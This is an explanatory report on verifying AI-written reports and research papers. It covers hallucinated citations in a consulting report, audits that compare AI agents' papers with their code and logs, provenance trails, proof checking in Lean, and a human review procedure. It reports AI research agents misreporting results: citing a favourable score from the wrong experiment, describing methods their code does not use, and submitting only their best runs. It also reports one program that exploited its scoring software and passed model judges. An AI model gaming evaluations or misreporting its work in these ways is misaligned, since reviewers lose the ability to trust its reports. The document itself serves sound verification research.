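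Other cases would have been harder for a verifier. The source for a claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentions agents, but they are human staff, and verifiers often accept near misses of this kind. One footnote seems to have been placed two paragraphs too late, so a verifier would have flagged it without identifying the misplacement. For the 12 vague references, a verifier would have had no source to read, so the right output would have been "could not check". Even for the other 33, someone first had to work out which page KPMG meant, because the references had no web addresses.

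Checking only the citations would have missed the errors in passages without footnotes. The report said, without a footnote, that the airline Emirates had a chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant and cannot do that. The report also said "KPMG research" had found that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for what looks like the same question. A verifier could find that conflict only by searching for the survey.

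GPTZero inferred from the pattern of mistakes that an AI tool had produced the references and many of the case studies. It suspects that nobody at KPMG checked them before publication. A quick look at the railway's press release would have exposed that claim. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) records that GPTZero also found fake footnotes and fabricated citations in four reports by PwC, another large consulting firm.

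The errors also spread. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and some of them repeated its claims. GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report. If a new AI-written report repeats the 55% figure and cites KPMG, a source check should pass that claim, because KPMG's report contains the figure.

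## Checking AI-written papers against data, code and logs

KPMG's case studies were about other organisations, so a checker could compare them with what those organisations had published. A research paper also reports new results. If an AI system runs an experiment and writes that its method is 87% accurate, the evidence for that claim is in the paper's artefacts, such as its code and logs, and not in any earlier publication.

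When an AI system writes a paper about its own experiments, it produces both the claims and the evidence for them, whereas a cited page normally comes from someone else. The evidence is also harder to search, because a folder of experiments can hold thousands of numbers, many of them nearly identical, while an article may give a figure only once.

### Following one number

Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, traced a number in a paper by Sakana AI Scientist-v2, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. The task was to distribute language models across computer chips, and the paper reported a score of 25.39, where higher is better. A full check of such a number has four links:

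| Link | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to table | The paper is consistent with itself | Whether any experiment produced the number |
| Table to result file | The system saved that value | Whether the value belongs to the experiment described |
| Result file to code | The submitted code produces the value when someone reruns it | Whether the code does what the method section says |
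| Code to run log | The original run used the stated settings and data | Whether other runs went worse, and whether the experiment was sound |

The value 25.39 was in a real result file, but it came from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The code in the system's submitted solution scored 22.79. The model writing the paper had received summaries from every stage and picked a more favourable score from the wrong stage. A checker that only searched the files for 25.39 would have accepted it.

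### Numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this kind of mistake is. Its October audit used *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems and submitted a paper with all their working files. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had assessed each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed its integrity test. Most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work, such as a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The judge almost never found results that an agent had typed directly into the code.

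Two of the researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. They could trace 158 of the other 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the files only with a different meaning, and six did not appear at all. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the files contained that number only as a time in seconds.

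Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate, after adjusting for how they chose the sample, that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong result. They conclude that misattribution is a bigger problem than invention. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and could be labelled "wrong source". The standard deviation looks like a mix-up, but the 1.57 could easily be a coincidence.

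Their own checker uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the surrounding words, or with the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to that number.
3. It scores how well the wording around the number matches the label of each value.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are the same claim with a slightly different number.

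If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ the set of words in a value's label and file name, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats every decoy's. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number.

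Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number and asked it for a label. The two methods made opposite kinds of error:

| | Fixed-rule checker | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers accepted, of 53 | 7 (13%) | 19 (36%) |
| Traceable numbers not accepted, of 158 | 80 (51%) | 8 (5%) |

All 19 of the model's false acceptances were numbers from the wrong source. The checker makes fewer of these mistakes, but most of the numbers it fails to certify are fine, so a failure is a reason to look closer, not evidence of misconduct. The two methods work well together. On 129 claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

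The comparison between agents is less secure. The checker certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the papers rather than the layout of the files, because the checker found about half of the traceable numbers in their labelled sample whichever agent wrote them. But they chose certified numbers from each submission to make up about 40% of that sample, which would tend to even out the rates. If the checker was right to certify 76% of one agent's numbers, it must have found at least 76% of that agent's traceable numbers, which is well over half. Some of the gap could therefore come from clearer file labels.

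### Papers that do not match their code

A number can come from the right run and still be misleading if the code doesn't do what the paper describes. In *Beyond the Text* (September 2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues looked for such mismatches in 188 code repositories that an automated research system had published with its reports. They could audit only 96. Most of the others lacked a necessary dataset or trained model.

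The researchers' manual audit found at least one inconsistency between paper and code in 28 of the 96. In ten, the code implemented a substantially different method from the one in the paper. In seven, information from the test data had leaked into training or tuning, which can make a method look better than it is. Running the code reproduced the reported numbers for only 33 repositories, though the researchers attribute most failed runs to practical obstacles such as missing files. In one case, a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page.

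Of the 33 that did reproduce their numbers, eight had code that did not match the paper. Rerunning the code would have cleared all eight. Someone also has to read it, and Shen and colleagues built a model-based auditor, ReAgent, to do both jobs. They compared its reading of the code with OpenAI's Codex and with an earlier auditing method, running all three on GPT-5.4. The published rates imply these counts:

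| Auditor | Inconsistent repositories caught, of 28 | Consistent repositories wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Earlier method | 28 | 66 |

The earlier method missed no problems because it flagged almost everything. ReAgent was much more selective, but about two in five of its flags were wrong. It reached the right decision on both the code and the rerun for 68 of the 96 repositories (70.8%). Claude models suggested possible problems to the researchers who set the correct answers, so the researchers may have missed problems that the models overlooked.

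The May audit by Meng and colleagues covered 75 papers. Five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems. The researchers work at Google Cloud and built one of the systems, ScientistOne. Fixed procedures decided some of their checks, and language models voted on the others:

| Check | Decided by | Sakana AI Scientist-v2 | AutoResearchClaw | DeepScientist | AI-Researcher | ScientistOne |
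|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score reproduced | Rerunning the code | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Code broke the task's rules | Model vote | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| References hallucinated | Database lookup, with a model for near misses | 0 of 159 | 3 of 196 | 42 of 201 | 21 of 222 | 0 of 337 |
| Method section matched the code | Model vote | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

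For the first check, a model extracted the score from the paper and a program compared it with the score from the rerun. The comparison left out one problem because that problem's score depends on the computer's speed. To allow for random variation, the program accepted any difference up to the larger of 1% and three standard deviations of repeated scores.

AI-written papers can pass one check and fail another. Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but a fifth of its references did not exist, and two thirds of its method sections did not match the code. AutoResearchClaw did worst on methods, apparently because the component that writes the paper is never given the logic of the final program, so it makes up algorithm names and descriptions from notes about the experiments. Even ScientistOne once described "LLM-guided evolutionary search" when its program followed a fixed procedure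 and never called a language model.

The ranking may not be fully reliable. Meng and colleagues designed the checks alongside the winning system, and had to rewrite much of Sakana's system to make it work on these problems. They advise against comparing Sakana's results on task rules and methods with those of the other systems. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failed scores came from missing helper files, which is a fault in the submission but not a false claim. People reviewed every failure on the first three checks, but the audit describes no similar review of the passes. One DeepScientist program exploited the scoring software and still passed, because only two of the five model judges flagged it.

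### Recording the evidence while writing

All three audits had to reconstruct links that the writing system could have saved. ScientistOne saves them by attaching a log line to each sentence that contains a number, and a program checks that the number in the sentence matches the one in the log line. Of the 639 numbers in its 15 papers, 627 passed, and Meng and colleagues found that at most four of the 12 failures were real mismatches.

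This test is weaker than it sounds because the program allows a difference of 5%, which is larger than many of the improvements that research papers report. It also compares only the numbers, so a sentence that points to the wrong experiment would pass if the values were close enough. Adding Alfaqeeh and colleagues' comparison of labels would help. They also suggest inserting values into the paper directly from the result files, because retyping them gives the writer a chance to pick the wrong one.

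Rasheed and colleagues want such trails to cover reasoning as well as numbers. They describe an AI-written paper whose goal was to make training cheaper. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the paper still presented it as an improvement in efficiency. The logs recorded what had run but not why the writer treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened. The proposed remedy links every claim to its sources through recorded steps of reasoning, with four measures of quality:

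- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of links between a claim and a source in which the source really supports the claim.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The last measure is the most useful addition, because a complete trail helps little if reading it takes as long as redoing the research. But a model would also write the reasoning steps, and it could record a plausible reason that had no influence on the result. A reviewer can still judge whether the recorded reason is good.

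### What accurate records leave open

A system can also mislead readers with records that are all genuine. Suppose it runs the same code 20 times with different random starting points, and the scores are normally distributed around 80 with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 20 scores will be about 81.9 on average. If the paper reports only that run, the number, code and log will agree, although the method's average score is only 80. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the study's author corrected for this selection. A checker can detect selection only if the system keeps the logs of every run, preferably somewhere it cannot delete them.

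This kind of check also cannot distinguish a good experiment from a bad one. If a paper accurately describes a comparison with a badly tuned rival method, its claims will still match the data, code and logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that their checker certifies where a number came from, not whether it is correct, and Shen and colleagues give a similar warning about consistent repositories.

The last step, from results to conclusions, depends on reasoning. The numbers before and after a wrong inference may be accurate, as with the unsupported total in the Westmark example. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find errors in reasoning. Experts in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban checked long solutions and marked where the reasoning failed. Eight models then had to decide whether each solution was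 flawed and, if so, explain the flaw.

Detecting that a solution is flawed turned out to be a different skill from identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model found the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions. When the researchers also gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution for comparison, it found the first error in 79% of them.

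Faulty arguments for a true conclusion were the hardest to catch. In one test, each argument correctly said whether a computer program worked but gave a wrong explanation. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these arguments, compared with 26% for human experts. Both scores are uncertain, because the low human score suggests that some of the answers were open to dispute, and another model decided whether each explanation of the fault matched the expert's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. This kind of error matters for checking research because a reviewer who has reproduced the final number has less reason to question the argument around it.

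### What a formal proof settles

Mathematics offers a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms. The program uses no confidence scores or human agreement rates, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it is.

People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches what the author meant. This became a practical problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers and quoted mathematicians advising the company, who called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, reported that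 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives several examples in which a proof's translation into Lean differs in small ways from the text it is supposed to verify. One is OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. The formal proof still establishes the theorem as written in Lean, but the mismatch means that Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

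Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every input, so none can translate every text faithfully. The result doesn't show how often translation fails in practice. A mathematician can still compare a single formal theorem with the sentence it translates, which usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

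### Four decisions for a person

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposed a procedure for this problem in November, prompted by OpenAI's release, which by then contained 719 manuscripts. The paper separates the author's claim, the artefact that a tool runs, and the resulting verdict. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is right for the artefact, which may still differ from the claim. This applies well beyond mathematics. For example, a statistics package can correctly analyse the wrong group of patients.

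In their framework, AI agents and software do most of the checking, and a person decides at four points:

1. *Before the check*, the person states the claims, what would count as confirming them, and how to read any wording that matters.
2. *After the tools have run*, the person reviews how the system interpreted ambiguous claims.
3. *After an audit comparing the artefacts with the claims*, the person decides what to do about each mismatch. The options are to try again, accept it with a label, change the claim openly or stop.
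4. *At the end*, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of who decided what.

The system fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so it cannot replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each tool's code is then translated back into a plain sentence and compared with the original claim. The auditor can also change one assumption and run the check again. If the check still passes even though that assumption should matter, the proof or calculation never used it.

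Eigner and colleagues tried the first part of the procedure on two short claims. One was that the maximum of $xe^{-x}$, for $x$ of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is $1/e$, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings with three mathematical programs. Lean and Wolfram Language disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB could settle neither. Only the author knows which reading was intended, and that choice is made at the second decision point.

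The trial illustrates the procedure but stopped before the audit, and it doesn't measure how many errors the procedure catches or how much time it takes. The same AI model wrote the code for all three tools, so it could misread a claim the same way each time, and the tools would then agree on the wrong statement. Eigner and colleagues suggest directing people to ambiguous claims, disagreements between tools and serious mismatches, but they acknowledge that this rule would not flag a claim that every tool misreads. A person could estimate how often that happens by comparing a random sample of the unflagged claims with their formal versions.
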